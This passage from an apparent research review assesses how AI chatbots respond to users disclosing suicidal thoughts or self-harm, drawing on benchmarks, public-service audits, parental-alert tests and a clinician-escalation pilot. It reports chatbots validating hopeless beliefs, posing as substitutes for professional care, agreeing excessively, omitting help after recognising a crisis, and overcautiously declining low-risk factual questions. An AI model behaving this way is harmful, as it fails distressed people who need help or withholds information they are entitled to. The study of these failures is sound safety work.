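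Later models do better with single messages, though unevenly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports a test of five models on 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. An LLM judge labelled each message as no crisis or as one of six kinds of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems, and dangerous risk-taking), then graded the models' replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Depending on the model, 0.26% to 2.79% of replies were harmful, but 60% of the messages contained no crisis, which lowers those rates. Grok-4-fast gave harmful replies to 17.5% of messages about self-harm, while gpt-5-nano's rate stayed below 1.2% in every category.

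Models performed worst when people disclosed nothing and simply asked for dangerous information. The models were more likely to answer such questions neutrally and factually, without asking why the person wanted to know.

### Models recognise a crisis more often than they act on it

DistressBench contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-injury. Of these, 299 have a single user message and nearly all the rest have three. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models on them and had three LLM judges vote on whether the final reply met each criterion. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Clinicians' own replies met 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria, so this score shows only that a reply can meet them.

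The models did best on criteria that only required them to avoid doing something. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those on directing the user to suitable help and 46.0% of those on practical steps to reduce distress.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these (12,824 of 36,337), the model still missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified for connecting the user with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

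Although a third of recognised crises were marked as failures, most of those conversations still offered help. Of 200 failed conversations the researchers examined, 94.5% offered some route to a person (82% did so in the final reply), and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Most failed because their guidance was incomplete or generic. In 21% of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply, the only one scored. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since the user can scroll up.

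The models seem able to do better. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but mostly did not choose that reply when asked only which was better to send. For criteria about directing people to help, 39% of the models' explanations included the argument that leaving the action out was right. Clinicians would have to judge whether that argument is sound.

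More urgent disclosures did not get better replies. Average scores were 70.0% when the user was planning suicide and 71.9% when the user was already acting. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations because a safety filter blocked the reply. The filter blocked replies in 34.2% of conversations in which the user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would count these blocked replies as successes.

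### Distress that emerges during ordinary tasks

In 77% of DistressBench conversations, the user states the distress openly. Peart and colleagues studied what happens when users only hint at it. Their design isolates the effect of scattering the hints, which sharply reduced the quality of replies.

Every conversation followed the same script of 21 everyday messages, such as requests for help with a text to a friend or a meal from a few ingredients. The researchers wrote nine sets of five hints, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three strengths each. They put all five hints into message 21, or one each into messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, or left them out as a control. They graded the reply to message 21, when the model had the same information whether the hints had arrived all at once or separately.

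Two of the support workers independently chose the reply they would expect in each case. Their scale had five steps: no acknowledgement, empathy only, a gentle suggestion to get support, a firm instruction to do so, and putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower expectation in the other three. Scattering the hints changed only one expectation, which one worker lowered by one step.

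The results depend heavily on the standard used. With scattered hints, GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of conversations. But the workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios, and GPT-5.5 met their standard only 3% of the time. Grok 4.3 completely ignored the distress in 57% of conversations with scattered hints, compared with 1% when the hints came together. Even Claude Opus 5, the best performer, put safety first in 56% of conversations when the hints were scattered, down from 92% when they came together.

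The researchers edited the combined hints slightly to read as one message, but the effect remained when they used the original wording. A bigger limitation is that they tested the bare models, with reasoning switched off and without the standing instructions, memory or separate classifiers that a finished product may have. Those additions might help, though they would have to catch the hints in a conversation mostly about pasta.

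Other tests had similar results. Peart and colleagues cite one in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal ideation but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Mpathic also found that chatbots handled explicit suicide risk fairly well but missed subtler signs, especially of eating disorders. Axios notes that AI labs pay Mpathic for advice on this problem, so the company has an interest in the result, but the academic studies, which do not have that interest, had similar results.

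### Companion apps compared with general-purpose models

Companion apps add characters, instructions and features to a language model, so testing the model alone reveals little about the app. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the apps through their public interfaces. The team, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, compared Replika and three Character.AI characters with Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A language model played six personas, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal ideation and one with a suicide plan. Each chatbot had ten 20-turn conversations with each version of each persona, for a total of 960.

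At the ideation stage, crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general-purpose models. An LLM judge also counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. It found five or more in 77–93% of conversations with each companion, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Character.AI character presented as a therapist had the highest rate.

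Grok 4.3 is an exception to the division between the two kinds of product. It is a general-purpose model, but it reached 82.5% on the same measure, and 100% when the user had a plan. A deployer therefore can't infer a chatbot's safety from its product category.

The harm counts call for some caution because nobody compared the judge's ratings of actual conversations with human ratings. Six experts did review the definitions of the behaviours, but two of them rejected the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when the user moved from ideation to planning. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and the products it rated included one from OpenAI. One of the Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully. The referral figures are probably more reliable, because it is easy to see whether a reply directs someone to crisis help, and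 a gap of 77 percentage points would still be large if some ratings were wrong.

### How well the pattern holds across studies

VERA-MH provides a check on DistressBench's main finding because it used different conversations, questions and graders. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The clinicians almost never found that a chatbot had overlooked the risk. But in more than half of their ratings, they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was safe.

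| Test | Did the models notice the risk? | What went wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues, 25 models | The median model met 82.5% of the recognition criteria | 35.3% of fully recognised conversations lacked a required action |
| Bentley and colleagues, three models | Clinicians found a missed risk in 1.5% of ratings | The chatbot failed to ask about suicidal thoughts or safety in 53.3% |
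| Areias and colleagues, GPT-5-chat without added safeguards | It ignored or dismissed an estimated 1.6% of risks | Its response was insufficient in an estimated 31.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, Grok 4.3 | It recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations | It showed five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5% |

The pattern of recognising risk but failing to act does recur, although the failures differ. In the first three tests the models mostly did too little, while Grok often did something harmful. There are also exceptions to the pattern. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of DistressBench's recognition criteria, so its main problem was recognition. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62–88% of conversations about ideation but only 17–28% of those about planning, when recognition mattered most.

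Models appear to miss indirect signs of distress, but graders see only the reply and can't tell whether a model missed a hint or detected it and carried on with the task. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team found that models gave neutral answers to risky questions even though models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to. Some apparent failures to recognize distress may therefore be failures to act on it. Developers need to know which it is, because better detection won't help a model that already detects the signs.

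### Whether an added safety layer helps

If models notice a crisis but do too little, giving them explicit instructions at that moment ought to help. Areias and colleagues tested this with Sword Health's safety layer and its written protocol. They started from 200 profiles based on real people's online accounts of their mental health. Each simulated conversation ran as usual until the layer confirmed a risk, then split into two branches, one with the protocol and one without it. Since both branches shared the same history, differences after the split should come from the layer.

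Five psychologists graded the responses without knowing that they were comparing two versions. The rise in proper escalation came almost entirely from fewer insufficient responses. The estimated share of insufficient responses fell from 31.5% to 6.2% for GPT-5-chat and from 63.9% to 4.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Excessive responses did not clearly increase. The psychologists' ratings of rapport stayed about the same for GPT-5-chat and improved somewhat for Qwen, so the protocol apparently didn't make the chatbots colder.

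This is good evidence that timely instructions improve replies to people at risk, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. The psychologists graded escalation only in conversations where they saw a risk, yet the layer also raised alarms in about 15% of the safe ones. Nobody measured how a safety protocol affects someone who doesn't need it. The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday chats, but crises are so rare there that most people who received the protocol could still be in no danger. Sword Health was also testing its own product, and the psychologists agreed only moderately about which responses were appropriate (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement).

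### Is a crisis referral a good measure of a good reply?

Many of these tests give credit for directing the user to a crisis line, and critics can fairly ask whether this measures only caution. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content, and interprets this as a sign that chatbots may have become so cautious that they miss chances to support people. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team saw this in gpt-4o-mini, which often apologized that it could not provide the help the user needed, then suggested a professional. A checklist that requires only a referral would pass that reply, but the team's judge typically gave it a 3 out of 5.

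The objection is sound against tests that only check for a phone number, but weaker against the newer findings, which rest on stricter standards. In most of the conversations behind DistressBench's 35.3%, the model named a crisis line or emergency service but still failed. The support workers in Peart and colleagues' study considered a gentle mention of support too weak in most scenarios. VERA-MH requires chatbots to ask about the danger and address whatever stops the user from seeking help. Giving full credit for any referral would have made the models look better in these tests.

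The companion apps made almost no referrals, and they offered nothing better that might have justified this. The judge recorded only 60% as much non-judgemental listening from them as from the general-purpose models. A referral alone does not make a reply good, but its absence is a warning sign when little else in the reply helps.

Detailed checklists reward long replies. In DistressBench, longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). The top model, whose median reply was 747 words compared with 320 for the typical model, fell to seventh place after a simple adjustment for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not get through 747 words. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that their overall score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

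### How far to trust the LLM judges

Nearly all these results depend on language models grading other language models. Belli and colleagues compared VERA-MH's first judge model with 15 clinicians on 75 conversations. It gave the same rating as a clinician only 41–60% of the time, depending on the question, and tended to be too lenient. The clinicians were also inconsistent with each other.

The developers then revised the questions and trained the raters. In the later validation, three of six clinicians rated each conversation. The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. DistressBench's panel of three judges likewise agreed with individual clinicians (0.73) somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64). A majority vote removes some of the noise in a single rater's scores, so the higher agreement does not mean the judges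 are more expert than clinicians.

For safety, the share of harmful replies that a judge catches matters more. Bentley and colleagues tested four models as judges, and these identified 77–85% of the cases that clinicians had rated by consensus as having a high potential for harm. The main judge overrated harm about as often as it underrated it, so its totals were roughly right even though it missed individual dangerous replies. A deployer can reasonably use such a judge to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to certify that a particular conversation was safe.

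Rankings are also more reliable than scores. When Rein and colleagues regraded everything with three other judges, the average score dropped by 4.5 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The rate at which models missed actions after recognizing a problem rose slightly, to 37.3%.

Clinicians can agree well on one question but not on another. DistressBench's clinicians agreed well on specific criteria for the final reply, but when they rated the safety of every reply in a conversation, their agreement was close to chance, and the researchers dropped those ratings. Training may also inflate agreement. All six clinicians in the VERA-MH validation worked for Spring Health, as did the researchers, so clinicians elsewhere might apply the same questions differently.

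### What a simulation leaves out

The VERA-MH clinicians also rated the simulated users' overall presentation as mostly realistic (a median of 4 out of 5) but their way of communicating as only somewhat realistic (3 out of 5), and complained that the users repeated themselves. The intended level of suicide risk came across in 72% of ratings, but the intended openness came across in only 37%. A persona that should only hint at suicidal thoughts may therefore state them, which makes the chatbot's task too easy. VERA-MH also has no personas under 18. DistressBench does, but its criteria for them do not test whether the help suits a minor.

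Most of the conversations are also short. Rein and colleagues added 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a single model misbehave. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often excessive agreement with the user. This shows that violations can occur in long conversations, but not how often they occur when nobody is trying to provoke them.

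Simulations can't measure that frequency, because researchers choose the mix of conversations. DistressBench's 35.3% is the share of crises that were fully recognised in a test set made up entirely of distressed users. To convert it into a number of people, a deployer would need to know how many of its users disclose such crises and in what words. Audits of live services also show that failure rates there can differ greatly from those on test sets.

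A simulation also can't show what happens to the person after the conversation. A simulated user can't ring the helpline and give up after 20 minutes on hold, tell a sister, or decide never to mention suicide to a chatbot again. The support workers' preferred response, putting safety before the task, might bring a real user into care or drive them away, but it would score the same on these tests either way. A deployer can make a good score one condition of launch, but Rein and colleagues warn against treating a high score on DistressBench as permission to deploy a model as a mental health product.

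## Audits of chatbots in public use

Once a chatbot is open to the public, its operator can read what real users wrote, rather than relying on invented ones, and estimate how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use. Outsiders rarely have access to those conversations, but they can open accounts, pose as users and record what the finished product does with all its classifiers and settings in place. These tests let them check whether a company has kept its promises, but don't give them a failure rate for ordinary use.

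### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations with Slingshot's chatbot Ash from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had opted in to sharing their data. They wanted to know whether people at risk of suicide or self-injury got crisis resources, either in a banner from the classifier or in Ash's own reply.

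The LLM judge assessed every conversation four times. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the live classifier had missed. They disagreed on only 11, and a third psychologist decided those cases.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs (out of four) that had to raise a flag | 1 | 3 | |
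| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-injury, not suicidal thoughts. In one, the user's last message contained an abbreviation that could mean self-harm, and nothing else in the conversation pointed to it. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number until two sessions later. In the third, the user got through an urge to self-injure with Ash's help. Ash had given this user crisis resources a week earlier and gave them again three days afterwards. The user later left a comment thanking Ash.

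Stamatis and colleagues call these "edge cases" rather than true misses, which seems fair for the abbreviation. The other two fail the audit's own standard of giving a helpline number every time, though a clinician might think Ash handled the third one well.

### What the two failure rates measure

The three failures amount to 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. The first rate is so low mostly because people seldom talk about suicide or self-injury. Even if Ash and its classifier had responded to none of the risks found in the audit, they would have failed in at most 536 conversations (the 456 that the classifier caught plus the 80 that psychologists confirmed), or 2.7% of the total.

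The 0.38% is more informative, but its denominator includes 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. A miss rate normally divides the misses by the number of real cases. That number is unknown here because the psychologists did not check the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught. The miss rate was 0.56% (3 in 536) if all of those were real cases, and about 1% if half were. Either would be a good result. The classifier alone caught at most 85% of the real cases among the flagged conversations.

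The change of threshold between the batches also affects the 0.38%. If the researchers had required three flags in September too, they would have counted 258 flagged conversations instead of 576, with the same three failures, and the combined rate would have been 0.62%. The absence of failures in December also does not show that Ash had improved, because a difference between three and zero could easily be chance.

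### Why the true rate may be higher

Stamatis and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged. If the judge and the classifier both missed a crisis, nobody saw it. The best evidence about the 19,200 conversations that the judge passed as safe comes from a separate check, in which clinicians read 600 random Ash conversations and found no risk in the 589 that the judge had passed. With no cases in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (three divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence). If the judge was equally accurate throughout the audit, up to about 100 of the 19,200 conversations could have involved a risk. Ash may have handled most of them properly, but the audit can't show whether it did.

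The judge's instructions could also lead it to miss people at risk. It was told not to flag urges to self-injure that the user was resisting with coping strategies. It was also told that a user who sought help and explicitly denied any intent to act usually needed no flag, even after wishing to be dead. These rules prevent many false alarms, but people at risk often deny that they are, and the psychologists could not correct the judge on conversations they never received. The finding of zero missed suicide cases therefore applies only to the kinds of case the instructions covered.

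Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot, which had an interest in the outcome. The researchers published the judge's full instructions and described each failure, so readers can check much of their reasoning. An outside team would still need the transcripts to find failures the judge missed. Users who agreed to share their data may differ from those who refused. The researchers also warn that results could be worse for people who have just left psychiatric care or who have acute psychosis or mania. The audit did not look for replies that encouraged delusions, and it did not count false alarms.

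### How the audit compares with the test sets

The same team ran four published test sets on Ash and on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, repeating each prompt 100 times. On two of the sets, every model gave safe replies at least 98.9% of the time, so these sets were too easy to show differences between the models. On ten harder prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 12–44% for the GPT models. When the team pressed the request in a second message, Ash's rate of harmful replies rose to 10%.

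The remaining test set had 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers recorded how often each model answered directly. Ash did so 11% of the time and the GPT models 54–68%. The researchers include the 11% in their range of failure rates for Ash, but a direct answer is not always a failure, since some of the questions were only about national statistics or the effect of a law. The GPT models always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, while Ash did so only 5% of the time, which may be overcautious.

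Stamatis and colleagues emphasise that failures were far more common on the test sets than in real use. This is expected, since few users write like a hostile tester, but the two results also measure different things. The tests measured harmful content from the conversational model alone, with the classifier switched off. The audit measured missing crisis resources in the whole system's replies, and nobody checked whether Ash's replies in the 20,000 conversations were harmful in other ways. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from gentler users, the classifier or the change of measure.

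### What OpenAI has published about ChatGPT

OpenAI has far more conversations to examine than Slingshot but has published much less detail about how it examines them. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if these rates still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 700,000 possible signs of psychosis or mania.

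Small errors can distort these estimates because the events are so rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.10%. Undercounting is also likely, since the 0.15% leaves out anyone who only hints at a plan or never mentions it.

OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reported that 91% of its replies were "compliant", up from 77% for the previous version. An automated grader counted a reply as compliant if it judged that the reply matched OpenAI's own written guide to good and bad responses, so the scores do not measure whether anyone was safer afterwards. On conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, which suggests that the earlier version had handled them poorly.

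OpenAI chose test conversations about suicide that were likely to provoke bad replies, so that the test would still leave room for improvement. The 9% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT mishandles everyday conversations about suicide. For real traffic, OpenAI gave only a relative change, an estimated 65% fall in non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.5 million users a week and one reply each, the first would leave about 52,000 poor replies and the second about 5,000. Outsiders can't tell which is closer without the actual rate.

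In a partial check, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. But these clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies, so many clinicians would apply a different standard from OpenAI's. The model's 91% compliance rate therefore shows only that it follows OpenAI's standard fairly closely.

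### The test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* promised stronger protections and more controls for parents. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk. These alerts cover suicide, self-harm and violence, and now also eating disorders.

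Two months later, the Los Angeles Times reported on an outside test of these alerts (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US child advocacy group Common Sense Media, created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Its testers posed as four invented teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-injured and two with eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, no parent account received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

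The testers did receive four alerts in a separate, much longer test on two other accounts. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts over several weeks from an account registered to a 13-year-old, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 450 prompts from a new account also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. These later alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, and no further alerts followed as those conversations continued.

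The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time would have little protection. OpenAI offered another explanation, telling Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The testers then found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing as a member of the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that alerts also failed well after that period.

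The linking delay probably explains some of the missing alerts, but not all of them. The evidence for the Institute's theory is also weaker than its wording suggests. The new accounts had less history than the older ones, but they had also been linked for less time and were on the free plan, while the account that received the later alerts was on a paid plan. A fairer test would link new accounts, wait a day or more, and then have half of them discuss homework for several weeks before any disclosure.

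Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, the three-hour wait was a serious flaw, because parents are especially likely to link accounts when they are already worried about a child. OpenAI's help page did not mention the wait until after the test. The Institute's testers found that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users, which makes it easier to have staff handle the alerts.

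The test included no ordinary teenagers, so it can't show how many false alerts a more sensitive system would send. Even a correct alert could be dangerous in some families. For example, one of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father.

Alerts also don't help teenagers whom the software treats as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts mentioned middle school and sometimes said the user was 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime.

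### Whether the teen version gave better replies

The testers had already tried ChatGPT in July and early August, so they could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
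| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The results are more mixed than the Institute's rating of "Unacceptable Risk" might suggest. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, and clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, in some areas better than before. For suicide and self-harm, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, but 88% gave some resource in both periods. For drugs or alcohol, the share that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

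The table does not show a change that may matter more. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often about whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% of replies contained a question. Tests with simulated users had already identified failing to ask about safety as one of the main weaknesses of chatbots, and this failure became much more common in a product that millions of people use.

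The comparison can't establish that the teen version caused these changes, since OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September. The Youth AI Safety Institute also did not measure how closely its testers agreed. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, makers of some of the products it evaluates help fund its work, although this does not clearly favour either side.

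OpenAI disputes the findings on hotlines and says its own, larger dataset shows that ChatGPT displayed more of them to under-18s during this period. Both claims could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or discuss a crisis, even if the share of crisis replies with a hotline falls. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that share for the weeks before and after the launch.

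### OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use

OpenAI released its own early findings in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* on the day the Institute published its test. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

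These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but the main concern is users in crisis, who may be among the 2% or may have a single ten-minute conversation that goes badly. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2% would be 200,000 people. The figures may also leave out teenagers whose accounts OpenAI treats as adult.

The result for break reminders needs a comparison group, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could create one by withholding the reminder from a random selection of eligible conversations. Reminders also seem to be rare. The Institute's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats might never get one.

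### Monitoring conversations automatically after launch

A single audit goes out of date when the operator changes the model or its instructions. An automated monitor can keep checking conversations after launch. Unlike a crisis detector, it also assesses the chatbot's replies.

Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, built a monitor called ASTRA at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. It uses a language model to check a whole transcript for eight problems, following instructions from clinicians. Four concern the user, such as thoughts of self-harm, and four concern the chatbot, such as responding badly to those thoughts. The team first had to replace the hosting service's standard content filter so that the model could process the material, and other operators of such monitors may need to do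 the same.

Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations to test ASTRA, about half of them with more than 30 turns, and made roughly half of the risks subtle. Two people then labelled each conversation, and a third settled disagreements. ASTRA identified every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms in that category. But it caught only 74% of the chatbot's inadequate responses to self-harm and 68% of its rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks. An operator who relied on ASTRA would therefore count the users who expressed thoughts of self-harm accurately but underestimate how often the chatbot failed them.

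Even the perfect score for users' self-harm is uncertain, because the test included so few conversations that the true specificity could be as low as 95%. About a fifth of the test conversations contained a disclosure of self-harm. If only 1% of real conversations did, then at 95% specificity only one alert in six would be correct. ASTRA's developers say it still needs testing on larger, real-world data.

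A monitor's flags also don't show which crises it missed, so operators need people to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. If 1% of conversations contain a crisis and the monitor misses a tenth of those, reviewers would find about one missed crisis in every 1,000 unflagged conversations, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could save time by using a more sensitive detector to choose which conversations to read, but they would not see any crisis that both systems missed, a problem that also limits the Ash audit.

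### What happens after the conversation

An audit of transcripts can show that the chatbot gave someone a helpline number, but not whether the person rang it. The Ash audit counts 77 of its 80 confirmed cases as successes because the chatbot gave crisis resources, although some users may have ignored the number or already tried it without getting help. The user who thanked Ash is encouraging, but people who felt worse afterwards may have closed the app without saying so. When someone never returns, the operator can't tell whether that person recovered, died, found a therapist or lost patience with the chatbot.

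Alerts to parents raise the same problem. An alert that arrives within minutes may lead to a supportive conversation, an argument or no response, and OpenAI's delivery records would look the same in each case. Finding out what happened requires contacting users and their families later, with their permission and a way to reach them. This was impossible with Slingshot's transcripts because they were anonymous.

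## Supervised pilots and clinical trials

A pilot is a deployment limited in users, time or scope, run to find out whether a wider one is justified. It can give researchers the permission and contact details they need to follow up with people after a crisis alert. In many pilots, a trained person also reviews alerts and decides what happens next.

### How the Sona pilot worked

The most detailed account of human escalation concerns Sona, a purpose-built chatbot that people use by voice or text. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports tests of Sona's safety protocol on two groups of US adults from Prolific and CloudResearch, which supply paid research participants. Phase 1, in April 2026, screened 624 people who were employed or had health insurance. Phase 2, in July, screened 650 and also required at least mild symptoms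 of depression or anxiety, because the researchers wanted enough disclosures of suicidal thoughts to test a new detector.

All participants filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. Its last item asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer except "not at all" triggered an alert, so the alerts covered passive and active suicidal thoughts as well as thoughts of self-injury. The questionnaire was a fixed form, so the language model could not reword the questions or misread the answers.

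Phase 2 added a detector, a separate language model (Claude Opus 4.7) that read each transcript after the conversation ended and raised an alert if it found suicidal ideation, self-harm or imminent harm to others. Summaries of earlier conversations could help it interpret the latest one but could not trigger an alert alone. Because the detector ran only afterwards, Sona had to handle disclosures during the conversation. It was instructed to respond to direct disclosures, and to ask directly about safety when several indirect signs appeared together, such as hopelessness and withdrawal from other people.

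When a participant's questionnaire triggered an alert, a pop-up told them that a team member would be in touch and gave details of 988, the US crisis line. The clinical team got a message on the workplace chat app Slack. The first clinician to respond claimed the case with an "eyes" emoji, then phoned the participant and asked the four standard Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which cover recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the participant answered yes to any of them, the clinician asked a fifth question, whether they were thinking of killing themselves right now, and classed the case as "acute" if they said yes. After any positive screen, the clinician offered a fuller assessment and, where needed, a safety plan. If the participant didn't pick up, the clinician emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over three days. In phase 2, clinicians could also send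 text messages.

The questionnaire was available only when clinicians were on duty, which was 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays in phase 1 and 24 hours a day, five days a week, in phase 2. Operators can't control when users bring up suicide in conversation, as they can with a scheduled question. In phase 2, only 1% of questionnaire alerts came on weekends, compared with 16% of conversation alerts.

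### Fast alerts but little contact

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive answer at the start | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Mean time to first contact attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Alerted people whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |

The phase 2 alerts cover the first 30 days of use. Of the 284, 234 came from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations.

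Glasner and colleagues found no alerts that failed to arrive, and clinicians usually tried to make contact within minutes. The phase 2 time is less certain because the researchers could calculate it for only 91 of the 284 alerts. The longest of those waits was 58 minutes, so the figure probably leaves out people who had to wait until Monday.

Most people did not respond, however. In phase 1, only two of the 56 people who had missed the calls acknowledged an email. Text messages worked better, accounting for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2. They probably explain part of the rise in the response rate from 31% to 42.4%, but the second group also had more symptoms and longer hours of cover, and each repeat alert gave clinicians another chance to reach the same person. Only 35% of the phase 2 alerts led to contact.

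Of the 172 people with an alert in phase 2, only 53 completed the ASQ with a clinician and only 15 made a safety plan. More than two-thirds of the people the system flagged as possibly at risk therefore had no completed risk assessment.

Many of those who did complete the ASQ answered no to all four questions (15 of 22 people in phase 1, and 30 of 71 assessments in phase 2). One reason is that the questionnaire item covers many people who are in no immediate danger. Some people may also admit to suicidal thoughts on a form but not to a stranger on the phone. A clinician who hears four noes can't tell which explanation applies.

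### The people whom clinicians could not reach

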